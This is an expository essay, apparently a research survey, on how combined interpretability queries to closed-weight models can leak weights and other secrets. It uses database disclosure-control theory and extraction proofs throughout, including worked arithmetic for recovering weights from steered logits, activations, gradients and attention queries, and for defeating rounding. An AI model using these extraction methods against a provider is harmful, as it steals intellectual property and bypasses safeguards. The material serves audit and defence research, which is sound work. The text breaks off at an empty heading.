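# Auditing sequences of interpretability queries for cumulative leakage of model secrets

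## Interpretability queries, model secrets and the disclosure problem

An interpretability query is a request to read an AI model's internal activity, or to change that activity and observe the effect on the output. Researchers outside AI companies want to send such queries because a model's answers do not show how it produced them or which dangerous abilities ordinary prompts fail to bring out. The companies that run the most capable models mostly keep them closed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term closed-weight model for one that people can reach only through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to the company's servers, or by similar means. The company, here called the access provider, wants to keep certain facts about the model secret, but answers to interpretability queries carry information about those facts. Even if one answer reveals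 almost nothing, several thousand together may reveal a great deal. Auditing a sequence of queries means working out what the whole sequence discloses.

Statistical agencies faced this problem much earlier. From the 1970s onward, computer scientists studied how people could extract individual records from a confidential database by asking only for totals and averages. Little published work applies their results to interpretability queries on a closed model. Most of the evidence comes from related settings: databases, models that return only text or probabilities, and open models whose internals anyone can inspect. A proof or attack from one setting may not carry over to another.

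### Weights, activations and layers

A large language model receives text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Most current models share a design known as the transformer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, set out its parts. The model first looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. These vectors then go through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions, and the feed-forward block transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total, the residual stream:

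x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The weights are the learned numbers inside these blocks and lookup tables. After training, they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers that the model computes from the weights and a given input, including the state of the residual stream after each layer. Activations can therefore leak information about the weights.

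The final step of the model shows this most plainly. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the score of a token t, its logit, as

logit_t = z · u_t = z₁u_t₁ + z₂u_t₂ + …

where z is the last layer's activation after rescaling, and u_t is the set of output weights that belongs to token t. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. So a logit is a total of weights, each multiplied by an activation. The totals are long ones. According to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the open LLaMA models have between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers in z, and 32,000 tokens to score.

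### What each query returns

Output probabilities reveal the least about a model's internals. An API may return the log probabilities of the few most likely next tokens along with its text. Chlenski and colleagues point out that outsiders can get no more than this from most widely deployed closed models. The Claude and GPT-5 families do not return even these probabilities.

A request to read activations returns a vector for each token at each chosen layer. Researchers seldom interpret the raw numbers directly. They may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as whether it is true, from the activation. With the logit lens, they multiply an intermediate activation by the output weights to see which tokens score highest partway through the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents an activation as a much longer list of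 features, most of them zero. People can name many of these features.

Interventions go further and change an internal value during a run. In activation patching, as *MURANO* (2026) defines it, the researcher takes an activation from a run on one input, inserts it at the same place in a run on another, and measures how the output changes. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable, and then restores the original activation at one layer and one token position. The query returns the share of the lost probability that this recovers. Ablation replaces a value with zero or its average and returns the resulting drop in performance. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a particular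 way. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes the usual way to obtain this vector, which is to record activations under two contrasting conditions and take the difference.

Gradients measure how fast an output would change if an internal value changed slightly. One backward pass through the model computes them for many values at once, including weights. Multiplying a gradient by its value gives an attribution, which estimates how much that value contributed to the output. A more careful method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual value, so that the contributions sum to the total change in the output. Attributions take little compute but are approximate, so researchers usually confirm the important ones with patching or ablation.

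That confirmation takes many runs. Zhang and colleagues note that testing causes properly requires a separate run for each component, so the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of components. For a ten-token prompt in a forty-layer model, the Space Needle experiment needs 400 patched runs to cover every position and layer. An honest researcher thus produces a long, systematic series of nearly identical queries, and a thief may do the same. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model* (2026), which covers ordinary text queries, observes that extraction attacks rely on many individually plausible requests, and that the suspicious signal may be weak in each one and build up only over many.

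The provider has some choice about what to return. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, point out that a researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing their exact values, and can learn something from ablating a component without knowing what it held before. Withholding these values reduces what each answer contains, though the effect of an ablation still depends on the weights. In their survey of 66 AI safety papers, little of the interpretability work was done through an API. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models built by the researchers' own organisations, nine studied open-source models and two used a mixture.

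### What the provider wants to withhold

Weights are the most valuable secret. Anyone who has them all can run the model without paying for its training and without the provider's safeguards. Architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of the parts, is worth less but is easier to give away, since even one number can be revealing. Carlini and colleagues explain that the width of the residual stream often tracks a model's total size. They also quote OpenAI, which withheld such details about GPT-4 because of "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". The safety argument is that an attacker who knows more about a model can attack it more easily. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likewise argues that stolen internals make later attacks easier and can let attackers defeat defences that only restrict outputs.

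Other secrets take the form of text. Hidden reasoning is the intermediate working a model generates before its final answer. Evaluators ask for it because it can show abilities and risks that the answer does not, but a competitor could use it as training material. The system prompt holds the standing instructions a company places before the user's text. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) put the system prompt among the least sensitive items an evaluator might receive, but they warn that leaked configurations can expose intellectual property and help attackers. Training records could let competitors copy how a company selects its data. They may also contain private information about real people, and protecting that information is the database problem in its original form.

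The last secret is copyable capability, the model's skill itself, which an attacker can steal through parameter recovery or distillation. Parameter recovery obtains the weights, either exactly or up to a change that leaves the model's outputs the same. For example, multiplying the output weights by an invertible matrix and applying the inverse to z leaves every logit unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for this reason, nobody can recover a transformer's output matrix exactly from its logits alone. Distillation trains another model to imitate the target's outputs, without obtaining the target's weights. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes an attack in which the attackers wrote prompts for one particular task, collected ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's replies, and trained a much smaller model on them.

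*JudgeStealer* contrasts "functionality extraction" with "component extraction", while *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the recovery of weights as a type of functionality extraction. Under either terminology, the difference between recovering a model's parameters and copying its behavior matters for auditing. Parameters are a definite set of numbers, so an auditor can ask how closely a set of answers determines them. Distillation produces a better or worse copy of the model's behavior, and the copy learns from the provider's ordinary, useful answers.

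Charnock and colleagues say that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse engineer a model, perhaps even to recover its weights. They think providers can reduce this risk by offering the access through an API, so that the weights never leave the company's servers. This protects the weights file but doesn't limit what someone can calculate from the answers, and they acknowledge that log-probabilities from an API can reveal architectural details.

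### Two harmless totals

Data holders use statistical disclosure control to release statistics without revealing individual records. Some methods suppress figures or merge categories, and others add small deliberate errors to the data. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide by specialists from European statistical offices, describes a trade-off between risk and usefulness, with publishing nothing at one extreme and publishing the original records at the other. An agency has to decide how much risk it will tolerate, then find the most useful release that stays below that level. For databases that answer questions on demand, the handbook's standard is that a user should not be able to infer anything about a specific individual from successive queries taken together.

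*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives a simple example of how a database can fail that standard. An electrical engineering department has one female professor, and the database gives salary totals for groups but not individual salaries. If it reports that all twelve professors together earn $960,000 and that the eleven men together earn $885,000, the difference, $75,000, is the woman's salary. A rule against totals for very small groups would have allowed both requests, because each total covers a large group and looks safe by itself. The salary is revealed only when the two are combined.

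*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) defines the problem in general form using two sets of data. The UNKNOWN set is what a user must not learn, and the KNOWN set is what the user already has, from earlier answers or from elsewhere. The KNOWN set grows as the user asks a sequence of queries, and the database is compromised once the two sets overlap. Under the paper's test, a sequence of answers discloses an entry exactly when every database consistent with those answers has the same value for that entry.

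Their example has nine political donors and twelve permitted totals, each covering three donors who share an attribute, such as an industry or a region. Treated as simultaneous equations, the twelve totals have a single solution, so anyone who collects them all can compute every donor's gift, including the first donor's $60,000. With prior knowledge, a user needs far fewer queries. A user who already knows the first donor's gift can take the sugar industry's total of $120,000, subtract the Northeast's $90,000, and add back the known $60,000 to get another donor's gift of $90,000 after two queries.

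Dobkin and colleagues concluded that ordinary access control, which determines who may perform which operation on which file, cannot solve this problem, because the decision to answer a query has to depend on what the user has already learned. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose for AI evaluators are closer to ordinary access control. They are defined by what an evaluator may see or change, ranging from "black-box" (outputs only) through "grey-box" to "white-box" (full access to internals), so two evaluators at the same level may have gathered very different amounts of information.

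### The same problem inside a model

The parts of the database problem have counterparts in model access:

| Statistical database | Closed AI model |
|---|---|
| Confidential record | A weight or other model secret |
| Statistic, such as a salary total | An activation, an output probability or the effect of an intervention |
| Group that the statistic covers | The input text and the place in the model that the query concerns |
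| Analyst | Researcher |
| Statistical agency | Access provider |
| What the analyst knew beforehand | Published details, and open models of similar design |

The salary subtraction works almost unchanged at the output layer. Take a toy model in which z has only three numbers, 2, 1 and 3, and the output weights for some token are 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8. The logit is 1.0 − 1.2 + 2.4 = 2.2. If a researcher steers the model by adding 1 to the second number in z, the logit falls to 1.0. The difference, −1.2, is the secret weight. For a model with 4,096 numbers in z, one plain run and 4,096 steered ones would disclose the whole output matrix if the provider allowed steering at exactly this point and returned precise logits for all tokens. The matrix would be in the model's own coordinates, without the ambiguity that protects it from someone who sees only logits. This is arithmetic on the formula above,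 not an attack on a deployed system. Most of a model's weights sit behind non-linear steps that one subtraction cannot undo, and reconstruction theorems are needed to establish when longer calculations can.

The comparison with statistical databases is imperfect. An analyst chooses groups from a fixed population, whereas a researcher can write any number of new inputs. One exposed salary is a failure for a statistical agency, but one exposed weight out of billions harms nobody, so a provider has to decide how many weights, at what precision, would amount to a loss. For a system prompt or a model's width, a single disclosure may be enough. Dobkin and colleagues' test for exact disclosure is also too narrow here, because weights with small errors may still make a working copy. Denning and Schlorer already counted approximate disclosure as disclosure. The comparison fits distillation worst,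 because an agency can publish the general pattern while hiding individuals, but a provider whose secret is a capability wants to protect the general pattern itself.

A provider that opens a model to interpretability queries faces three questions. Can someone reconstruct a model secret by combining answers when no single answer contains it? Can the provider tell from the record of queries and answers that this has happened or is about to happen? Can the provider guarantee in advance that total leakage will stay below a fixed limit, whatever the researcher asks?

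## Proofs that many harmless answers reconstruct a secret

The salary calculation works because the database gives exact totals. An agency could round its answers or add a small random error to each one. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors do not give individual records the lasting protection many statisticians had hoped for. Someone who collects enough answers can recover nearly all the secrets in a database, even if every answer is slightly wrong.

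### The Dinur–Nissim theorem

The theorem concerns a database of n people, each with one secret bit, such as 1 if the person has a disease and 0 if not. A query picks out a subset of the people, and the true answer is the number of 1s in that subset. The data holder's reply may differ from the true answer by up to a limit that the attacker knows. An attacker who cannot ask about people by name can instead define subsets by other known facts that tell them apart, such as age and postcode, as Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*.

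Dinur and Nissim gave two attacks. In the slower one, the attacker asks about every subset, which takes 2ⁿ queries, and then looks for any list of n bits that fits all the answers to within the error limit. The true list fits, and others may too, but none of them can differ from the true list in many bits.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a secret value of 0 or 1, and the attacker asks how many 1s there are in every possible group of them. Each answer is within 50 of the truth. Consider a guess that is wrong about 250 people. At least 125 of the errors must be of the same kind, say 1s guessed as 0s. One of the queries covers exactly 125 people with this error. The true answer is 125, so the reply must be at least 75. If the guess were right, the true answer would be 0 and the reply would be at most 50, so the guess is impossible. The attacker doesn't need to know which query rules it out,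 because they have asked them all. The same reasoning eliminates any guess with more than 100 errors of either kind, so any surviving guess is wrong about at most 200 people and right about at least 80% of them. In general, if each answer is within E of the truth, a surviving guess is wrong about at most 4E people.

Nobody could carry this out on 1,000 people, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is a number with 302 digits. Cohen and colleagues show that the huge number of queries is partly unavoidable when answers are this inaccurate. A data holder could secretly delete a random half of the records and scale up the totals from the rest. It could then answer exponentially many queries with an error of about 5%, and no attacker could recover 75% of the bits, because half of them no longer affect the answers. (This would be a poor way to protect people, since the half that remains has no protection at all.)

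The faster attack needs far fewer queries but more accurate answers. The attacker chooses random subsets, including each person with probability one half. Suppose a guess is wrong about m people. On a random subset, some errors raise the guess's total and others lower it, so they partly cancel. The remaining error is typically about √m, or larger if most errors go the same way. A guess with 10,000 errors will therefore often miss the true total by about 50, which the attacker will notice if the answers are accurate to within 10. Each query has a fair chance of exposing any particular bad guess, so the chance that the guess survives shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. Since there are only 2ⁿ possible guesses, not many more than n queries are enough to eliminate all the bad ones.

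This is where the square root in the theorem comes from. If the error in each answer is small compared with √n, the attacker recovers all the bits except a share that shrinks toward zero as n grows. For a million people, √n is 1,000, or 0.1% of the population. The attacker can use linear programming, a standard method for solving large sets of inequalities, instead of checking guesses one at a time. It finds a list of fractions between 0 and 1 that fits all the answers, and the attacker rounds each one to 0 or 1.

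Dinur and Nissim's version used on the order of n log² n queries. Five years later, Dwork and Yekhanin's *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* cut this to exactly n, with subsets fixed in advance and a calculation that takes about n log n steps. The subsets are chosen so that, if every answer is within E of the truth, the squared errors in the n recovered values add up to at most 9E². A bit comes out wrong only if its recovered value is off by at least one half, which adds at least 1/4 to that sum, so at most 36E² bits are wrong. With 1,048,576 people and answers accurate to within 10, the attacker gets at most 3,600 bits wrong, about a third of one percent.

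According to Dwork and Yekhanin, earlier work had shown that the attack still succeeds if about 24% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, provided that the rest are accurate and the attacker may use randomly weighted sums. Limiting the number of queries can help. Dwork and Nissim point out in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that heavy noise is needed only when the number of queries is not small compared with the size of the database, and that a limit below that size may be realistic for a very large database.

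The theorem gives a noise level below which a database certainly fails to protect privacy. A database with more noise may still be unsafe, because other attacks can reveal whether a particular person is in it. Differential privacy, which grew out of this work, guarantees a limit on how much the answers can depend on any one person's data.

### Solving for a linear layer

These results concern databases, and the nearest equivalent inside a model is a linear layer. Transformers contain many linear layers, each of which multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W to produce an output y = Wx. Each number in y is a total, like a logit, calculated from x and one row of W. The row corresponds to the list of secret bits, and x to the choice of subset.

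If the input has d numbers, then d inputs determine the whole matrix, as long as they are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Put the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y. Then Y = WX, and multiplying by the inverse of X gives

W = Y X⁻¹

Here is an example with d = 3, in which a researcher sends three inputs and receives three outputs:

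| Input x | Output y |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (−0.7, 1.5, 0.6) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (−0.4, −0.2, 1.6) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (1.3, 0.5, 0.4) |

Call the weights in the first row a, b and c. The first number in each output gives a + b = −0.7, b + c = −0.4 and a + c = 1.3. Adding the first and last equations and subtracting the middle one leaves 2a = 1.0, so a = 0.5, and it follows that b = −1.2 and c = 0.8. The other two rows work the same way, and the full matrix is

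0.5, −1.2, 0.8
1.1, 0.4, −0.6
−0.3, 0.9, 0.7

Each output is a sum of two weights, so no single output reveals any of the nine. After two queries, the researcher still can't determine any weight in the matrix. The first row, for example, could be 0.5 + t, −1.2 − t and 0.8 + t for any number t, since all of these fit both answers. The third query looks no different from the first two, but its answer determines all nine weights. Dwork and Yekhanin observe the same pattern in the database attacks, where an attacker learns nothing definite until the number of queries approaches n and then learns almost everything. An auditor who waits for the first disclosed weight may therefore get no warning before the whole matrix is disclosed.

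Counting queries can mislead an auditor too. Activations come as one vector per token, so if a provider returned both the input and the output of the same linear layer, one prompt of 4,096 tokens would supply 4,096 pairs. For a layer of that width, an auditor could solve for every weight, provided the input vectors were linearly independent and the numbers exact. This follows from the algebra and is not a reported attack. Any limit modelled on Dwork and Nissim's would therefore have to count the numbers a provider returns, since a limit on requests could still allow all the layer's weights to be recovered.

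### Rounding the answers

If the provider rounds every output to a whole number, the answers for the first row become −1, 0 and 1, and the same calculation gives weights of 0, −1 and 1 instead of 0.5, −1.2 and 0.8. The researcher then learns little more than the signs of two weights.

A researcher who is allowed to choose the inputs can easily get around this by multiplying them by ten. The true outputs also grow tenfold, so the first row now returns −7, −4 and 13. Rounding leaves these unchanged, and the researcher recovers the weights exactly. A provider can prevent this by limiting the size of inputs or by making the error grow with the output. Repeating the same query does not help against rounding, which gives the same result every time, but it does help against random noise added afresh to each answer. Averaging 100 independent answers typically reduces the error tenfold.

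Dwork and Yekhanin prove a similar result for databases whose queries may multiply records by whole numbers. An attacker can recover any chosen bit with high probability, even if just under half of all possible queries get arbitrarily wrong answers, provided the multipliers are large enough compared with the error in the other answers. The number of queries needed does not depend on the size of the database.

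A researcher who can only read activations, not choose them, is in a weaker position because the inputs may be linearly independent but nearly parallel. For example, the first row gives −0.700 for (1, 1, 0) and −0.692 for (1, 1, 0.01). The difference, 0.008, is one hundredth of the third weight, so the weight is 0.8. If the provider rounds to two decimals, the answers are −0.70 and −0.69, and the estimate becomes 1.0. With one decimal, the answers are identical and the estimate is 0. Cohen and colleagues mention the general condition that reconstruction tolerates noise when the matrix of queries has no small singular values, which roughly means that every direction in the space of secrets visibly affects the answers.

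Weights also differ from bits in that an attacker cannot round away the error. A bit recovered as 0.9 can safely be rounded to 1, but a weight can be any number. The Dinur–Nissim attacks extend to secrets that are real numbers, but they guarantee only that most recovered values are within 1 of the truth. That accuracy is useful for ages or salaries and nearly useless for weights of 0.02. A provider still could not rely on this error to protect the weights, since larger inputs or more accurate answers shrink it.

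### Gradients and a two-layer network

Matrix inversion by itself does not get through a non-linear step such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved a reconstruction theorem for networks with one layer of these units:

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁ · x, 0) + … + w_h max(A_h · x, 0)

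The network has d inputs, h hidden units and one output. The vector A_i holds the input weights of unit i, and w_i is the weight of that unit in the output. The attacker may ask for the value of f at any input and its gradient with respect to the input, which a basic saliency map shows to help explain a model's decision.

Without ReLUs, the model would be linear, w · x, and its gradient would be w. One gradient would therefore reveal all the weights, whereas a model of 784-pixel images would take 784 ordinary outputs. With ReLUs, the gradient is the sum of w_i A_i over the units that are switched on. It stays constant until the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps.

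The attacker looks for the jumps by drawing a random line through the space of inputs and using binary search to find two points very close together with different gradients. With high probability, exactly one hidden unit has switched between them, so subtracting one gradient from the other gives that unit's weights, up to sign. If the gradient is (0.2, 1.6) on one side and (1.2, 1.6) on the other, the unit has weights (1, 0) or (−1, 0). This is the same subtraction as in the salary example, with the hidden unit in place of the female professor. After finding all h units this way, the attacker uses 2h ordinary outputs to work out the signs.

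The whole procedure takes on the order of h log h queries for a network with h hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs, d. An attacker who saw only outputs would need about d times as many queries with the same method. Gradients reduce the number of queries because each one returns d numbers. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters, and each gradient gives the attacker 784 numbers.

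Milli and colleagues assume that each weight vector A_i has length one, that no two of them point along the same line, and that they are all linearly independent. Anyone can rewrite a network to satisfy the first two assumptions. The third means there can be no more hidden units than inputs, and feed-forward blocks in transformers usually have more. The proof also assumes that the gradients are exact. Chen, Klivans and Meka, in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, later dropped the requirement of linear independence and used outputs alone, but proved a weaker result. Their method finds a network whose average squared error is small on normally distributed inputs, but not necessarily the original weights.

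### Attention

In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied attention, the other main part of a transformer. They began with a single attention head, which has a matrix W and a vector v. W sets how much weight the last token gives to each token in the sequence, and v converts each token into a number. The head outputs the weighted average of these numbers. Because softmax produces the weights, the output is a non-linear function of W.

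The attacker gets around the softmax by keeping the sequences very short. With only one token, that token gets all the weight, and d queries of this kind reveal v. With two tokens, the softmax reduces to an S-shaped curve that the attacker can invert. For example, suppose a toy head takes single numbers as tokens and has v = 2 and W = 1.5. For the one-token sequence (1), it returns 2, which is v. For the two-token sequence (2, 1), the values are 4 and 2 and the head returns 3.635, so the first token had a weight of (3.635 − 2)/2, or about 0.818. The natural logarithm of 0.818/0.182 is 1.5, which is W.

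In d dimensions, each two-token query gives one linear equation about a column of W, and d independent queries determine the column. The total is d + d² queries. The only condition on the weights is that v is not zero, since a head with v = 0 always outputs zero and reveals nothing. In practice W usually has a low rank r, so far fewer than d² numbers define it, and on the order of r × d queries suffice. The paper gives 128 and 4,096 as typical values of r and d, which would make r × d about 524,000, compared with nearly 17 million for d².

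Rounding loses information where the curve is flat. If W were 10, the two-token query would return 3.9999. Rounded to 4.00, this implies that the first token had all the weight, and W could be any large number. The attacker can then move the tokens closer together. The sequence (1.1, 1) returns 2.146, or 2.15 after rounding, which gives an estimate of about 11. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that this kind of scaling works in general if the weights have a known size limit and the non-zero entries of v are not too close to zero. The error allowed in each answer shrinks in proportion to 1/d when everything else stays fixed. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, an attacker can approximate W, but not recover the scale of v, from answers that reveal only whether the output is positive.

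They also extended the method to a one-layer transformer with a single attention head, followed by a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). They send a sequence and its negative, then subtract the outputs. This cancels the ReLUs, so they can solve for the attention head as before. Recovering the ReLU network requires a separate method, such as that of Milli and colleagues.

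These proofs let the attacker submit any vectors as tokens. A chatbot user can't do that, because text selects vectors from a fixed list, but a researcher who may patch or steer activations comes much closer. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) shows how much choosing inputs helps in the simple case of a classifier that outputs yes above some threshold and no below it. Finding the threshold to within one part in a thousand takes on the order of a thousand random examples, but about ten chosen ones. An analyst of a statistical database has nothing quite like this freedom, since the records already exist.

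### Weights that no answer can determine

Most models use several attention heads in parallel, and Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that queries cannot always determine the parameters of each head. If two heads have the same W, only the sum of their v vectors affects the output. No query of inputs and outputs could distinguish a case where one head contributes 30% of that sum and the other 70% from a case where each contributes half. They also found that the parameters are unique, except for the order of the heads, when the heads operate in mutually perpendicular parts of the input space.

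Heads that share a W give a model little protection, because merging them and adding up their v vectors leaves its behavior unchanged. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) recover this merged version without needing the heads to be perpendicular. For H heads, their method takes exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or 131,057 for eight heads and a width d of 64.

The ambiguity that Carlini and colleagues found in the output matrix also arises inside attention. In a real transformer, W is the product of two stored matrices, and Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, note that compensating changes to the two leave every output the same. They therefore aim to recover "effective" parameters, which combine whatever the outputs cannot separate. The ambiguity gives a provider little protection,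 because a thief can use a working model without knowing the original matrices. But it could mislead an auditor who applied Dobkin and colleagues' test for exact disclosure to the stored weights. Because many sets of stored weights fit the same answers, the test could show no leak even when someone already had a copy with identical outputs. The auditor would have to apply the test to the effective parameters instead.

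Hidden units that never switch are a more serious obstacle to extraction. The attack on ReLU networks finds a unit by the jump it causes, and a unit that stays on for every permitted input causes none. Zheng and colleagues point out that normalisation inside a transformer restricts the inputs to a limited region, so some units may never switch. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) considers attackers who see only a classifier's chosen label. It finds that some units are off so rarely that switching them would take a number of queries exponential in the network's depth, and that missing these units corrupts the recovery of later layers. The paper also offers a method that handles such units, so this obstacle may be temporary.

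Depth remains the main gap between the theorems and a production model. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) addresses identifying stacks of several attention layers from a finite set of inputs, but omits feed-forward blocks and normalisation to keep the mathematics manageable. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) cautions that access to numerical outputs does not reduce the exact recovery of a deep network to ordinary linear regression. Several stages of its extraction needed gradients, hidden activations or the true weights of earlier layers. An attacker with only outputs would have none of these, but interpretability queries return gradients and hidden activations.

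### Learning the behaviour without the weights

A proof about distillation can avoid most of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on how the original model computes its answers. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) imagine a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every pair of continuation and next token. Each entry is the model's logit for that token, adjusted so that the logits for each context average zero. If the table has rank d, every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. They prove that when the table is close to low rank, an attacker who can request next-token logits for any text can build a model with nearly the same output distribution. The time and number of queries needed grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

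Access to logits matters because even models of rank 2 can represent a problem that computer scientists widely believe can't be learned efficiently from random samples of text alone. If they are right, no general proof of this kind is possible for attackers who only collect samples, though those attackers may still be able to copy the models that companies sell.

The theorem covers those models only if the table's approximation error falls like 1/d raised to a sufficiently large power, where d is the permitted rank. Golowich and colleagues measured a power of about 0.1 in an open model, OLMo2-1b, so doubling the rank reduced the error by only about 7%.

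## Proofs about checking a query history for disclosure

A provider that logs every query and answer can check the log in two ways. In offline auditing, it checks whether a finished set of queries and answers has already disclosed a secret. In online auditing, it checks each new query against the earlier ones before answering, and refuses if the answer would complete a disclosure. Vitaly Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe offline auditing as detecting breaches after the fact and online auditing as preventing them.

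Proofs about databases show that some audits take little computation, others are probably infeasible for large cases, and no algorithm can carry out certain very general ones. The difficulty depends on the kind of query, the values a secret can take, and what counts as disclosure. In *Auditing SQL Queries*, Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008) considered offline audits of whole batches of queries in SQL, the standard database language. They compared several definitions of a suspicious batch, which differ in how reliably they detect disclosure and how much computation they need.

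### Sums of unrestricted numbers

The simplest case is a database that gives exact sums of real numbers. Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, showed how to store the whole history of such queries compactly and check it. Their method, called Audit Expert, keeps the queries as rows of a matrix with one column per record. An entry is 1 if the query includes that record and 0 if it does not. Suppose a database of four salaries has answered three queries:

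| Query | Row of the matrix |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| x₃ + x₄ | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₄ | 1, 1, 0, 1 |

The user can add, subtract and rescale the answers, and doing the same to the rows shows which combinations of salaries the user can calculate. After the first two queries, the rows reduce to (1, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each row combines at least two salaries, so the user can't calculate any single salary. After the third query, the rows reduce to (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The last two rows contain one salary each, so the user can calculate x₃ and x₄. The user also knows the total of x₁ and x₂, but neither salary.

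A unit vector is a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The span of the queries is the set of all rows that someone can make by combining them. The answers disclose a record exactly when its unit vector lies in that span. The auditor only has to look for a reduced row with one nonzero entry, according to a theorem in *Protecting Private Information for Two Classes of Aggregated Database Queries* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022). If there is no such row, nothing leaks, because each reduced row starts with a salary that appears in no other row. If the row also contains a second salary, the second salary could be higher or lower and the starting salaries could shift to compensate, leaving every answer the same.

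Yang and colleagues report that maintaining the matrix through k queries takes on the order of k² time. Storage is also limited, because the matrix for a database of n records can have at most n independent rows. A query that only combines earlier ones reduces to a row of zeros, which the auditor can discard.

Chin and Ozsoyoglu recommended the method for small databases. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* later argued that it also suits large ones in a static mode, in which the data holder fixes the set of answerable queries beforehand. Choosing that set well is harder than checking it. In the example, the database could safely have answered any two of the three queries, and an online auditor answers the two that arrive first. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that releasing as much information as possible without disclosing a record is NP-complete.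 No known method solves every large NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The matrix test can also fail if the database reports anything besides sums. Suppose it reports that two people's values have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The mean gives the row (1, 1), which passes the test. But the values must add up to 2 and their squares to 4, so one value is 0 and the other is 2. A user who knows which person has the larger value learns both values. Yang and colleagues had to derive separate conditions for databases that report means and variances together.

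### Records with few possible values

Sums can disclose more when the records can take only a few values. Shmatikov gives an example with four secret numbers:

x + y + w = 1
y + z = 1
x + z = 1

If the secrets can be any real numbers, the answers determine none of them, because x = y = t, z = 1 − t and w = 1 − 2t fit all three answers for any t. If the secrets are bits, the last two equations still make x equal to y, but both cannot be 1, because the first total would then be at least 2. So x and y must be 0 and z and w must be 1, but the matrix test detects no disclosure.

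Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2003) proved in *Auditing Boolean attributes* that deciding whether a set of exact sums discloses any bit is coNP-complete. An auditor can give a short proof that the answers don't disclose a bit by showing two databases that fit all the answers and differ in that bit. To prove disclosure, the auditor has to rule out every database in which the bit is different, and no known method always does this quickly or with a short proof.

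The short proof in Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, uses the fact that queries whose answer is "exactly one of these three bits is 1" can encode any logical condition on bits, with the help of some extra bits. A variant of their argument shows that having the true data helps an auditor little. Deciding whether all the conditions in a long list can hold together is a standard NP-complete problem. If we add a bit z and weaken each condition to "this holds, or z is 1", any database with z = 1 fits them all, so the auditor can be given one as the true data. The value of z is then disclosed exactly when no database with z = 0 fits, which means the original conditions contradict each other. A fast and always correct auditor would therefore solve the NP-complete problem quickly.

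These results describe the worst case, and an auditor can instead use a quick test that refuses some safe queries. Shmatikov describes one from Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the auditor answers only while every bit has a partner with the opposite value that appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping the two values leaves every total unchanged, so no one can tell from the totals which bit has which value.

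Checking for partial disclosure can be harder still. Jonsson and Krokhin found that, for some kinds of query on records with three possible values, an auditor can quickly check whether the answers determine a record's value, but checking whether they narrow it to two is coNP-complete. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a later paper on databases with sensitive parts, calls protecting only against exact reconstruction a weak security model. Its own standard, full deniability, forbids any leakage about the sensitive data.

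### Refusals that reveal the data

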